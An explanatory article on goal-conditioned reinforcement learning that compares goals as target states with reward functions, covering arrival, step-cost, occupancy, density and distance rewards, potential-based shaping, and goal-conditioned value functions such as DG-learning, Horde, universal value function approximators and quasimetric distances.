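# Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning: goals as target states compared with reward functions

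## Two meanings of "goal" in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, using a numerical signal, the reward, as its only measure of success. In the textbook version, the program learns one task. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains a single program on a family of tasks. At the start of each attempt, the program receives a target, such as a position for an object or a photograph of how a table should look, and it earns reward for reaching it. If the training went well, a user can later get a different result by supplying a different target, without retraining the program.

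The person who specifies the task must supply a reward function in one version and a description of an outcome in the other. Whether descriptions of outcomes can replace reward functions depends on what counts as a goal, and researchers have never agreed on one use of the word.

### States, actions and returns

The standard model for a task such as putting a cup on a shelf with a robot arm is the Markov decision process, in which time runs in discrete steps. At each step, the learner (the agent) observes the state s of its surroundings and picks an action a, and the surroundings return a next state s′ and a reward. For the arm, the state might consist of the joint angles and velocities and the cup's position, and the action might be the motor voltages.

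Transition probabilities, written p(s′ | s, a), give the chance of each next state. If the gripper opens just above the shelf, the cup might stay upright 95% of the time and tip over otherwise. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is the Markov property. Sutton and Barto (2018), in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, treat this property as a restriction on what may count as a state. For the arm, joint angles alone are not enough, because an arm at rest and an arm in mid-swing can have the same angles but very different futures. Including the velocities in the state solves that particular problem.

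A Markov reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step based only on the current state, the action and the next state. In Sutton and Barto's example, a pick-and-place robot might earn +1 for every object it picks up and places, and a small negative reward on each step for jerky motion. A policy π(a | s) is a rule for acting that gives the probability of each action in every state.

A good policy has to look past the next reward, since an arm that earns reward only for a placed cup gets nothing while it reaches, grips and lifts. The quantity to maximise is therefore the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

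G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the faster route is worth more even though the reward function has no term for speed. The discount factor also sets a rough horizon, which Murphy puts at about two seconds for γ = 0.95 at ten steps a second. That value would be a poor choice for an arm that needs ten seconds to place its cup, because the reward would be multiplied by 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006.

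The value V(s) of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. A cup held firmly halfway up has a higher value than a cup lying on the floor, even though neither state gives any reward at that moment. Solving the task means finding a policy that maximizes the expected return from the starting states.

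### The reward hypothesis

The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton put forward in 2004, links this setup to the word "goal". In Sutton and Barto's version, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected cumulative sum of one scalar signal. On this view, the arm's goal is to collect as much reward as it can, and the cup and the shelf matter only because the reward function refers to them.

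*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) combines the reward hypothesis with the computer scientist John McCarthy's description of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts the hypothesis as one of its dogmas. Bowling and colleagues worked out the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds, which are part of the question of what rewards can express.

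The reward hypothesis is a claim that can be true or false only if "goals and purposes" has a meaning independent of reward; otherwise it is a definition. Bowling and colleagues and Abel and Ho both supply an independent meaning. Bowling and colleagues start with preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and ask when a reward function can reproduce those preferences. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat reward as a notation whose meaning is a ranking of policies. On this view, a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. If the arm earns reward only for a placed cup, a reward of 7 and a reward of 1 make exactly the same policies best.

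Sutton and Barto's textbook uses "goal" in two senses within a page. It defines the agent's goal as maximal reward, then advises designers to choose rewards so that, in maximising them, the agent "will also achieve our goals". It warns that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them while losing the game. Such a program would achieve its goal in the first sense, but not the outcome its designers wanted, which was to win the game. Bowling and colleagues distinguish the two cases by calling goals subjective when the preferences belong to the agent doing the maximising, and objective when they belong to a designer.

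### A goal as a state of affairs

Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022) write in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* that "goal" "lives a conflicted life" in the field's terminology. Alongside the official use, they find a long-standing informal one, which also appears in Sutton and Barto's book, in which goals are accomplishments such as grasping a spoon or getting to the refrigerator. This second use is older than the reward hypothesis. In classical planning, which Abel and Ho trace to the 1950s, a goal is typically a predicate on states of affairs, meaning a condition that is either true or false of the world.

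"The cup is on the shelf" is such a condition. Anyone can check it by looking, without knowing what else would have earned reward or how much. The task is also finished once the cup is there, whereas a robot arm that earns +1 for every cup it places can always earn more.

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, borrows a stricter definition from psychology, in which a goal is a mental representation of some future thing that an organism commits itself to approach or avoid. Read literally, this definition implies that an arm trained on one fixed reward function has no goal. The arm receives rewards during training, but it has no access to the function that produces them, and no part of the trained policy's input represents the cup's destination. If the destination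 changes to the lower shelf, the arm has to learn again.

### The goal-conditioned decision process

The remedy is to make the destination an input. A goal-conditioned decision process keeps the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor of the ordinary model and adds a few parts:

- The **goal space** G is the set of goals the agent may receive. For the arm, a goal g could be three coordinates that say where the cup should end up.
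- The **goal map** φ takes a state and returns the goal which that state achieves. Here φ(s) is the position of the cup in state s, and it ignores the joint angles and everything else.
- The **success predicate** is the yes-or-no test of whether a state satisfies a goal. A natural one for the arm is that φ(s) lies within two centimetres of g.
- The **goal-conditioned policy** π(a | s, g) takes both the current state and the goal as input.

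The reward now also depends on the goal. In Murphy's basic definition, it is 1 if the current state equals the goal and 0 otherwise. Taken literally, this would require the arm to match every joint angle and velocity in the target state, even though the task is only to put a cup on a shelf. The goal map and the two-centimetre tolerance loosen this requirement, so many different states count as success for one g. The arm can be in any configuration as long as the cup is in the right place.

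Training then looks for a policy that does well on average over goals. Each attempt begins with a starting state and a goal drawn from some distribution, and the objective is the expected discounted return

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁, g) ],

where the average covers the starting states, the goals and the randomness in what follows. The transition probabilities have no g in them. Cups fall in the same way whichever shelf the arm is aiming for, so a lesson about gripping learned on the way to the upper shelf remains true on the way to the lower one. Colas and colleagues use this to mark off multi-goal learning from multi-task learning in general. In the latter, tasks may differ in any component, physics included; goals differ only in their reward functions.

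Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning fits the ordinary mathematical model. If we enlarge the state to (s, g), with g constant throughout an attempt, the goal-dependent reward is a Markov reward function on the enlarged states, π(a | s, g) is an ordinary policy, and the usual theory applies unchanged. The goal-conditioned version also separates the goal from the state of the world, and a learning algorithm can exploit that separation.

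The idea is about as old as modern reinforcement learning. Leslie Kaelbling published "Learning to achieve goals" in 1993. In 2011, Sutton and colleagues presented Horde, which learns many value functions in parallel. In 2015, Tom Schaul and colleagues presented universal value functions, where one learned function covers every goal. In 2017, Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues presented hindsight experience replay, which turns failed attempts into training data for the goals they did reach.

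### The narrow and the wide sense

This literature also uses "goal" in a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, a goal is a target for the agent to reach, either a state or an observation such as a camera image. The goal in Murphy's reward for s = g is of this kind, and so are the arm's three coordinates, which fix one feature of the target state and leave the rest open.

In the wide sense, a goal is any parameter that selects a reward function. Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair (z, R), where z is a compact code for the goal, called its embedding, and R is a goal-achievement function that measures progress towards it. Informally, they describe goals as constraints on one or several consecutive states, such as a single target image or the instruction to find a red object or a wooden one. This informal description still seems like a broader version of the narrow sense. The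 formal definition is more permissive, because its form allows R to be any reward function.

Lintunen, Ady and Guckelsberger (2024) draw that conclusion explicitly in *Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL*. They treat a goal as an indicator of which reward function the agent is maximising, so any behaviour that a reward function can define counts as pursuing a goal. Their experiments show how much such a goal can differ from a target state. In one, a simulated running robot, the Half-Cheetah, has twenty goals that are only labels. A second network, the discriminator, estimates from the robot's state which label the robot is following. The reward is log q(g | s) − log p(g), where q is the discriminator's probability for the correct label and p is the probability with which that label was selected. If all twenty labels are equally likely, the reward is zero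 when the discriminator does no better than chance and about 3 when it is certain of the correct label. Training produces twenty ways of moving that an observer can tell apart. Nobody chose these movements beforehand, and "goal 7" has no meaning until training links it to one of them.

The 2015 paper on universal value functions uses "goal" in the wide sense, in line with Sutton's earlier usage in Horde. Its formalism gives each goal its own reward function. But Lintunen and colleagues cite the paper, together with Kaelbling's, for the intuition that a goal is a state the agent should reach.

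Whether it makes sense to ask if goals can express as much as rewards depends on which meaning of "goal" is used. In the wide sense they can, because for any reward function we can define a goal space with a single goal that selects it. Every ordinary reinforcement learning problem is then goal-conditioned, with one goal. We learn nothing about goals from this, because the reward function still specifies the whole task and somebody still has to write it.

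The narrow sense of "goal" limits what a goal can express. The robot described earlier earns +1 for placing a cup and loses a little for jerky motion. A target position for the cup captures the reward for placement but not the penalty for jerkiness, because the cup can reach the same spot smoothly or violently, and checking its final position can't distinguish the two. The question of expressive power is what a target state leaves out, and how much of that a goal can capture when it may also specify a set of states, a sequence of events or whatever a sentence describes.

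## How a reward is derived from a goal

To train the arm to move the cup to a target position, somebody has to choose a rule that turns the success predicate into a sequence of rewards to maximise. The predicate applies to states, but training has to compare policies, and two policies that both get the cup onto the shelf can differ in speed, failure rate and whether the cup stays put. Different rules can make different policies best for the same goal.

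### Rewards for arriving

The plainest rule pays 1 on arrival, nothing before that, and ends the attempt. Let T be the first step at which the state satisfies the goal, with T = ∞ if the agent never gets there. Discounting shrinks the single reward to γᵀ, which is 0 for an attempt that never arrives. The value of a policy under this arrival reward is therefore

V(s, g) = E[γᵀ].

Robotics papers often use a step cost instead, so that the agent loses 1 on every step until it arrives. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ACDC*, a training method for robotic manipulation, write the rule as

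r = 0 if ‖φ(sₜ₊₁) − g‖ ≤ ε, and r = −1 otherwise,

where φ is the goal map and ε is the tolerance. If every step before arrival costs 1 and the attempt then stops, the total cost is 1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹, which equals (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ). The value is

V(s, g) = −(1 − E[γᵀ]) / (1 − γ).

(The formula in *ACDC* omits the step cost for the last step, which lowers the exponent by one but doesn't change how policies compare.) For a fixed γ below 1, this value increases exactly when E[γᵀ] increases. The arrival reward and the step cost therefore rank policies in the same order, although their values differ. At γ = 0.99, an agent that never arrives scores 0 under the arrival reward and −100 under the step cost.

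This equivalence assumes that only arrival ends an attempt. Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2025), in *A tale of two goals*, point out that some states end an attempt whatever the goal is, such as a robot having fallen on the floor. Suppose a walking robot can reach its goal in 30 steps or fall over in 5. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.99, the return is −26.0 for walking and −4.9 for falling, so falling is the better policy. With the arrival reward, the return is 0.74 for walking and 0 for falling. A time limit that counts as an ending has a similar but milder effect under the per-step reward, because running out of time then gives a return no lower than arriving on the last step.

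### Speed against reliability

Suppose the arm has two ways of getting the cup to the shelf. Route A takes 10 steps and works with probability 0.9; otherwise the cup gets stuck behind a bracket permanently. Route B takes 30 steps and always works. Under the arrival reward, route A has an expected return of 0.9γ¹⁰ and route B has an expected return of γ³⁰.

| Discount factor | Arrival reward, A | Arrival reward, B | Step cost, A | Step cost, B | Better route |
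|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.814 | 0.740 | −18.6 | −26.0 | A |
| 0.999 | 0.891 | 0.970 | −109.0 | −29.6 | B |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | −∞ | −30 | B |

The two routes have equal value when γ²⁰ = 0.9, so the preferred route changes at about γ = 0.9947. The goal, the shelf and the physics are the same in every row. The goal doesn't specify how much reliability to give up for speed, so whoever sets the discount factor makes that choice.

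People usually choose the discount factor for reasons other than balancing speed against risk. *C-Learning* (Naderian, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues, 2020) reports that the typical choice is a value close to 1, such as 0.99, so that future rewards do not fade too much. The paper illustrates the conflict with a mouse that has to get past a cat. A shorter path is faster but more likely to disturb the cat.

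They give the policy a deadline h as an additional input and learn the probability of reaching the goal within h steps instead of a discounted value. In the shelf example, route A has probability 0.9 for any deadline of 10 steps or more, while route B has probability 0 for deadlines below 30 steps and 1 for all others. The user chooses what fraction of the best achievable probability is safe enough, and the agent works to the shortest deadline that meets this threshold. A threshold of 0.85 selects route A, and 0.95 selects route B. This still trades speed against reliability, but the user sets the trade-off explicitly and can change it without retraining.

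Raising γ would also favour the reliable route, but it makes learning harder. In an example from Naderian and colleagues with γ = 0.99, the best action reaches the goal in 5 steps and is worth 0.951, while an action that wastes two steps is worth 0.932. The learned values must be accurate to about 1% for the agent to pick the right action. By the same formula, γ = 0.999 requires about 0.1%. In *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation*, Zhang (2026) analyses the step cost in a simplified setting and finds that, far from the goal, the difference in value between good and bad choices can become small compared with the error in the learned values.

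Without a discount (γ = 1), the two arrival rules are no longer equivalent. The arrival reward measures the probability of ever arriving, and the step penalty measures the expected number of steps. Route A has a 10% chance of never arriving, so its expected total penalty is infinite. Any chance of failure, even one in a million, has the same result, so the step penalty can't distinguish a policy that fails 1% of the time from one that fails 99% of the time.

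Planning researchers study this problem as the stochastic shortest path problem. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) note that the standard model assumes the agent can reach the goal from every state, which rules out cases such as an aeroplane that may crash if it flies into a storm. They propose three wider classes of problem that allow dead ends. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) defines a dead end as a state from which no policy has any chance of reaching the end state, and finds such states by solving a separate problem that maximises the probability of arrival and ignores cost.

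A natural compromise would put reliability first and use cost only to choose among the most reliable policies. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) shows that a best policy in this sense may not exist. Suppose an agent can wait for free in front of a gate and must pay a toll of 1 to pass through to the goal. Each extra step of waiting multiplies the discounted toll by γ, so waiting one step longer is always cheaper, but an agent that waits forever never reaches the goal.

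### Arriving compared with staying

The arrival reward and the step cost both end the attempt at the goal, so it makes no difference to the score if the cup falls off the shelf a moment later. An occupancy reward pays 1 for every step spent at the goal and lets the attempt continue:

V(s, g) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ satisfies g) ].

This is the discounted occupancy of the goal set, up to a constant factor of 1 − γ. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) states the result for a single-state goal and calls the occupancy the "successor measure".

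Under the occupancy reward, an agent that reaches the goal at step T and stays there receives a discounted return of γᵀ/(1 − γ). If the agent can always stay at the goal, the occupancy and arrival rewards therefore favour the same way of reaching it. The choice between them matters when staying is difficult or impossible.

Serris and colleagues contrast a maze, which ends when the agent reaches the goal position, with a pole-balancing task, where the pole has to stay at equilibrium in the goal state until the episode ends. Suppose that "upright" refers only to the pole's angle. One policy whirls the pole round, passing through upright every 20 steps, starting at step 20. Another does what most people would call balancing: it builds up the swing more carefully, catches the pole at step 60 and keeps it upright. At γ = 0.99, the arrival reward gives the whirling policy the higher return, 0.82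 against 0.55, while the occupancy reward gives the balancing policy the higher return, 54.7 against 4.5.

The occupancy reward can also be the wrong choice. If the goal is to get a ball two metres up and the arm can reach only one metre, the arm has to throw the ball, and no policy can keep it there. One good throw is enough to earn the arrival reward. Under the occupancy reward, the best policy catches the ball and throws it again until the attempt ends, even if the user wanted only one throw.

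The same reward values can implement either a step cost or an occupancy reward, depending on when the episode ends, so it is easy to choose between them without noticing. If the episode ends on arrival, a reward of −1 away from the goal and 0 at the goal is a step cost. If the episode runs for a fixed time, each reward equals the occupancy reward minus 1, so every policy's return falls by the same constant and the ranking of policies depends on time spent at the goal. Readers have to check when a paper's episodes end, as well as its reward formula, to know which objective it uses.

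### Tolerance and the density form

In a continuous space, a cup almost never lands at exactly the target coordinates, so the rules so far need a tolerance ε. The choice of ε can also change which policy ranks higher. Suppose a careful grip places the cup within 1 cm of the target along the shelf, with every position equally likely, but drops it half the time. A loose grip never drops the cup but leaves it anywhere within 5 cm, again with every position equally likely. With a tolerance of 2 cm, the careful grip succeeds 50% of the time and the loose grip 40%. With a tolerance of 3 cm, the careful grip still succeeds 50% of the time, but the loose grip succeeds 60%. If both take equally long, the careful grip is better below 2.5 cm and the loose grip is better above it. Like the discount factor, the tolerance therefore sets a trade-off, here between precision and the risk of dropping the cup.

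If an attempt ends as soon as the goal is reached, a wide tolerance also encourages the agent to stop at the near edge of the accepted region, because that is the quickest way to succeed. An arm with a tolerance of 5 cm may therefore learn to leave the cup 5 cm short of its target.

In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) studied how errors in the success test affect learning. They trained a simple simulated arm to reach target positions and randomly flipped some of its rewards. The arm still learned when a large share of its real successes went unrewarded, but its performance dropped sharply when failures sometimes earned the success reward. This suggests that a test that is too strict does less harm than one that is too lenient, though random flips differ from a success region that is consistently too wide. Lin and colleagues then used the strictest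 possible test, rewarding a robot only when its camera observation matched the goal observation exactly. In a continuous space, that test would normally produce no successes, but their method works because it relabels recorded attempts with the observations they did reach.

The density form removes the tolerance ε. If the outcome is noisy and the goal has n dimensions, the chance of landing within ε of the target shrinks like εⁿ, so a learner rarely receives a reward when ε is small. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) divides the reward by the volume of the accepted region, which shrinks at the same rate, and then lets ε go to zero. The limit measures how densely the outcomes cluster at the target. In the shelf example, the density at the target is 0.25 per centimetre for the careful grip and 0.1 for the loose one, so the density form favours the careful grip.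 It is unsuitable if a cup 3 cm off target would be acceptable.

Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward directly as

r(s, a, g) = (1 − γ) p(s′ = g | s, a),

where p is the probability density of reaching the goal on the next step. To find its value, add up the rewards. The reward at step t is (1 − γ) times the density of being at g at step t + 1, and it counts with weight γᵗ, so

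Q(s, a, g) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ p(sₜ₊₁ = g | s, a).

The weights (1 − γ)γᵗ add up to 1, so this is a weighted average over future times. Suppose we stop the agent after each step with probability 1 − γ. The value is the probability density of the agent being at the goal when it stops, which happens after 100 steps on average at γ = 0.99. This is the continuous version of the occupancy reward, and Eysenbach and colleagues describe the objective as going to the goal and staying there. Because the value is a density, it can be greater than 1, and it changes if we measure positions in metres instead of centimetres. For any one goal, changing the units multiplies every policy's value by the same factor, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

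One advantage of this form is that no human has to specify a distance. It is still in use, for example in *ViSA* (Nakamura, Yamanokuchi and colleagues, 2026) for tasks with a robot arm and a robotic hand. A different method, also called *C-Learning* (2020), removed the reward function and presented goal-reaching as a problem of predicting and controlling future states. The result of Eysenbach and colleagues shows that such a prediction is still the value of a particular reward with a particular discount factor.

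### Distance rewards and potential-based shaping

All of these rewards are silent until the agent gets near the goal. A distance reward gives feedback on every step:

r(s, g) = −d(φ(s), g),

where d is usually the straight-line distance. The agent now minimises the discounted sum of its distances to the goal, which is a different objective from arriving. It goes wrong when there is a wall in the way. Suppose a robot is standing against a wall with its goal 1 metre away on the other side, and the way round takes 20 steps, during which the robot is 3 metres from the goal. At γ = 0.95, standing at the wall for ever scores −20 and going round scores −38.5. The best policy is to stay at the wall, so this dead end comes from the reward and not from the surroundings. Under the arrival reward, going round is better at any discount factor above zero, since it earns γ²⁰ and standing still earns nothing.

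With γ above about 0.98, the distance reward also makes the detour best. At γ = 0.99, the scores are −100 for standing still and −54.6 for going round. But the robot still has to discover the detour, and every early step away from the wall lowers its reward. A learner that tries small changes to its behaviour and keeps the ones that help can stay stuck, even though the optimal policy takes the detour.

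In *Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies*, Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2019) use a variant that counts the distance only at the final step of a fixed period. The robot is then not penalized for moving away from the goal as long as it gets back in time. With 20 steps or more, the detour scores 0 and staying at the wall scores −1. Nasiriany and colleagues still found that policies trained this way were too greedy on tasks with several stages, so they added a planner that picks intermediate goals. The corner would be a good intermediate goal for the robot at the wall. Another remedy is to learn a distance that reflects how long the journey takes.

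Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to add distance information without changing what is optimal. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For a goal-reaching task, Φ can be minus the distance to the goal. The proof, which *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives in a few lines, is that almost everything cancels. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) and the second step subtracts γΦ(s₁) again, and so on down the line. After N steps the shaping terms add up to

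γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The first term vanishes if the attempt never ends, γ is below 1, and Φ is bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started.

The robot at the wall starts with a potential of −1, and its reward is the arrival reward plus shaping, with γ = 0.99. If it stands still, each step adds a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−1) + 1 = 0.01, and the discounted sum over infinite time is exactly 1. If it goes round, it loses shaping reward on the way out and gains it on the way back, and the discounted sum at the goal is also 1. The detour's total return is therefore higher by the discounted arrival reward, γ²⁰ = 0.82, which is the same difference as without shaping.

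The reward must subtract points when the robot moves away from the goal as well as add them when it gets closer. If it only added points, the robot could step back and forth in front of the wall and earn 1 point every two steps. It would collect about 50 points this way, far more than the single point for arriving.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that shaping lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, the expected potential of the starting state. Shaping therefore preserves the whole ordering of policies, not just which one is best, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes. In the goal-conditioned case, the potential can also depend on the goal, because the goal is fixed before the agent acts. Shaping does not necessarily speed up learning. With straight-line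 distance as the potential, the robot's first step away from the wall still earns a negative reward, and a poor potential can slow learning even though it leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) states the guarantee for problems that run forever or have an absorbing state, a final state the agent never leaves. These conditions matter in practice because real attempts end. If a time limit stops the robot after 15 steps, neither policy has reached the goal, so both earn zero under the arrival reward. With shaping, the leftover term γ¹⁵Φ(s₁₅) favours the policy that stayed at the wall, because it leaves the robot 1 metre from the goal, compared with 3 metres under the other policy. Setting the potential to zero at the end of every attempt removes this term.

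The classical guarantee also assumes that the potential does not change over time. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that in current systems the guidance changes during training, as value estimates improve and feedback shifts. In Zhang's recent method, the agent learns the guidance from data. The method uses a learned value function to find intermediate states that seem to bring the agent closer to its goal, and adds extra reward there. On two standard benchmark suites, it did better on average than the same algorithm without the extra reward. The 1999 theorem would cover such a bonus only if it were a difference in potential.

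## One value function for every goal

Every rule for turning a goal into a reward gives each state a value that depends on the goal. A cup held just above the upper shelf has a high value if the goal is to put it on that shelf, and a lower value if the goal is to put it on the lower one. An agent that must be able to reach any goal needs all of these values. The most direct approach is to store each one separately.

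### A table over pairs of states

Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, did this with an algorithm called DG-learning, where DG is the distance to the goal. It keeps a number DG(s, a, g) for every state, action and goal: the expected number of steps from s to g if the agent takes action a first and acts optimally afterwards. Nobody has to write a reward function, because the goal is simply named and the algorithm counts steps. The count is 0 if s = g, and otherwise

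DG(s, a, g) = 1 + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · min DG(s′, a′, g),

where the sum runs over possible next states s′ and the minimum over next actions a′. This is one step plus the best count from wherever that step leads. To act, the agent picks the action with the smallest count for its current goal. Each recorded step can also update the entries for every goal, not only the one the agent was pursuing.

The drawback is that the table needs |S|² · |A| entries, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. A corridor of five cells with three actions needs 75 entries, but a floor of 10,000 squares with four moves needs 400 million. Kaelbling's companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, shrinks the table with landmarks. The agent stores counts only for nearby states and neighbouring landmarks, and steers towards the next landmark on the way to a distant goal. On a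 small grid, this version ran more than three times as fast and did better early in training, but ended up slightly worse because its routes bent towards the landmarks.

### The Bellman update on a corridor

The same idea works with rewards and discounting. The update for goal-conditioned values is the standard Q-learning update with g as an extra input:

Q(s, a, g) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, g) + α [ r_g + γ_g · max Q(s′, a′, g) ].

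Here α is the learning rate, r_g is the goal-reaching reward for the step from s to s′, and the maximum runs over next actions a′. The discount γ_g is 0 when the step reaches the goal, because later rewards don't count, and γ otherwise. An equation like this, which defines a value in terms of the value one step later, is called a Bellman equation.

Take a corridor with cells 1 to 5 and the actions left, right and stay. Set γ = 0.9, pay 1 for a step into the goal, and start every entry at 0. Nothing in the corridor is random, so α can be 1. The agent walks once from cell 1 to cell 5, and the algorithm then replays those four steps in order, for goal 5:

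| Pass | Cell 1, right | Cell 2, right | Cell 3, right | Cell 4, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The value moves back one cell per pass because each entry is updated from the one after it. Replaying the steps in reverse order would fill the row in a single pass. The reward here comes with the step into the goal, so a cell d steps away is worth γᵈ⁻¹ instead of the earlier formula's γᵈ, but the ranking of policies is the same.

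The same walk contains information about goal 3. The step from cell 2 to cell 3 gets the value 1, and on the next pass the step from cell 1 to cell 2 gets 0.9. The step from cell 4 to cell 5 has no value for goal 3 yet, because its value depends on the steps back to cell 3, which the agent hasn't taken. Once the agent has walked back from cell 5 to cell 3, going left from cell 4 is worth 1 and going right is worth 0.81, because going right adds two steps.

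Learning one estimate from another in this way is called bootstrapping. It is harmless in a table of 75 exact entries, but in a task of thousands of steps, where a neural network supplies every estimate, errors can pass from one estimate to the next.

### Horde

*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) moved from a table to a physical robot by running many separate learners, called demons, on one stream of experience. Each demon learns the answer to one question, which consists of a policy, a reward for each step, a final reward and a stopping rule. None of these has to relate to what the robot is currently doing. For "how long until I hit something?", the policy is to drive forward, the reward is 1 per step, and the stopping rule is a high reading on the front proximity sensor. Other demons learn how to act, for example to maximise a light sensor's reading.

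Only one policy can drive the robot at a time, so the demons have to learn about their own policies from behaviour generated by another policy, which is called off-policy learning. In one experiment, the robot spun left and right at random for 100,000 steps while eight demons each learned to maximise a different sensor. All eight ended up close to optimal. A single demon that controlled the robot while it learned needed about 25,000 steps, so learning eight skills took four times as long as learning one. In another experiment, the robot wandered around a pen for eight and a half hours, and a demon trained on the recording could then typically turn the robot towards a light and drive straight to it.

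The demons share only the robot's sensor features. Maximising a ninth sensor requires a ninth demon that learns from scratch, even if the new sensor is right next to one that another demon has already learned to maximise.

### A single network for states and goals

Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, replaced the collection of demons with one learned function V(s, g). They reasoned that nearby goals have similar values, just as nearby states do. A network that takes the goal as an input can use this similarity to estimate values for goals it has never trained on.

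The obvious design feeds the state s and goal g into one network together and trains it to match known values. Schaul and colleagues found a faster method with two stages. The first stage arranges the known values in a table with one row per state and one column per goal, then factorises the table by finding a short list of numbers x(s) for each row and y(g) for each column whose dot product x(s) · y(g) is close to the value in the table. This stage doesn't use descriptions of the states or goals. The second stage trains one network to compute x(s) from a description of the state and another to compute y(g) from a description of the goal. The dot product of the two networks' outputs then estimates the value of a new goal from any state. In a small two-room grid with deadly lava squares, the two-stage method learned about ten times faster than training everything together.

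They scored the resulting policies from 0 for random behaviour to 1 for optimal behaviour. Lists of only seven numbers gave a score of about 0.9 in the lava grid. In a grid with four rooms, the policies stopped improving once the lists reached a short length, while the predicted values kept getting more accurate as the lists grew. An agent only needs the values to rank its actions correctly, so they can contain a good deal of error.

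The network did much better on unseen goals that lay among its training goals than on goals beyond them. When it was trained on a random half of all cells as goals, it reached what Schaul and colleagues call a useful level of quality on the other half. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, where each goal was to eat one particular pellet, they trained the network on 29 pellets and compared its values for five others with those of demons trained on those five. The values looked alike, though the paper gives no score for the resulting play. The hardest test used the four-room grid with training goals in only three rooms. The policy scored 0.24 on goals in the fourth room, which is better than random but far from mastery, even though that room looks much like the other three.

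Most of these experiments trained the network on correct values or on values from demons. When Schaul and colleagues trained it directly with the Bellman update, learning was prone to instability. They had to fix part of the design in advance, and the policies were still not optimal. However, the network generalised well once it had seen about a quarter of the state-goal pairs.

### Values as distances

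A function of two states has more structure than a function of one. Let d(s, g) be the smallest expected number of steps from s to g. Then, for any third state w,

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g).

Going to w first and then on to g is one way to reach g, so the shortest route to g can't be longer than that. This is the triangle inequality, which distances on a map also obey. Unlike them, d can be different in each direction. A cup can get from the shelf to the floor in one step, but the arm may need thirty to put it back. A distance that obeys the triangle inequality but may differ by direction is called a quasimetric.

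A learned distance can easily lose this asymmetry. In *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Venkattaramanujam, Crawford and colleagues (2019) learn a distance equal to half the average length of a round trip. By this measure, the cup on the floor and the cup on the shelf are 15.5 steps apart in either direction. The average is a reasonable test of whether two states are close together, which is what they wanted it for, but it doesn't show whether a step is hard to undo.

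Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023) proved in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* that the optimal value function of any goal-reaching problem with step costs is a quasimetric with a minus sign, and that every quasimetric arises this way from some such problem. With a single fixed goal, by contrast, the value function can have any shape.

Their method uses a network that can only represent quasimetrics. Training pushes randomly chosen pairs of states as far apart as possible while keeping the distance across each recorded step no larger than that step's cost. They compare this to pulling on two objects connected by chains, which can move apart only until the shortest chain is tight. In the corridor, every recorded step is a link of length 1, so cells 1 and 5 end up 4 apart. If the data also contained a jump from cell 2 to cell 5, the distance from 1 to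 5 would shrink to 2.

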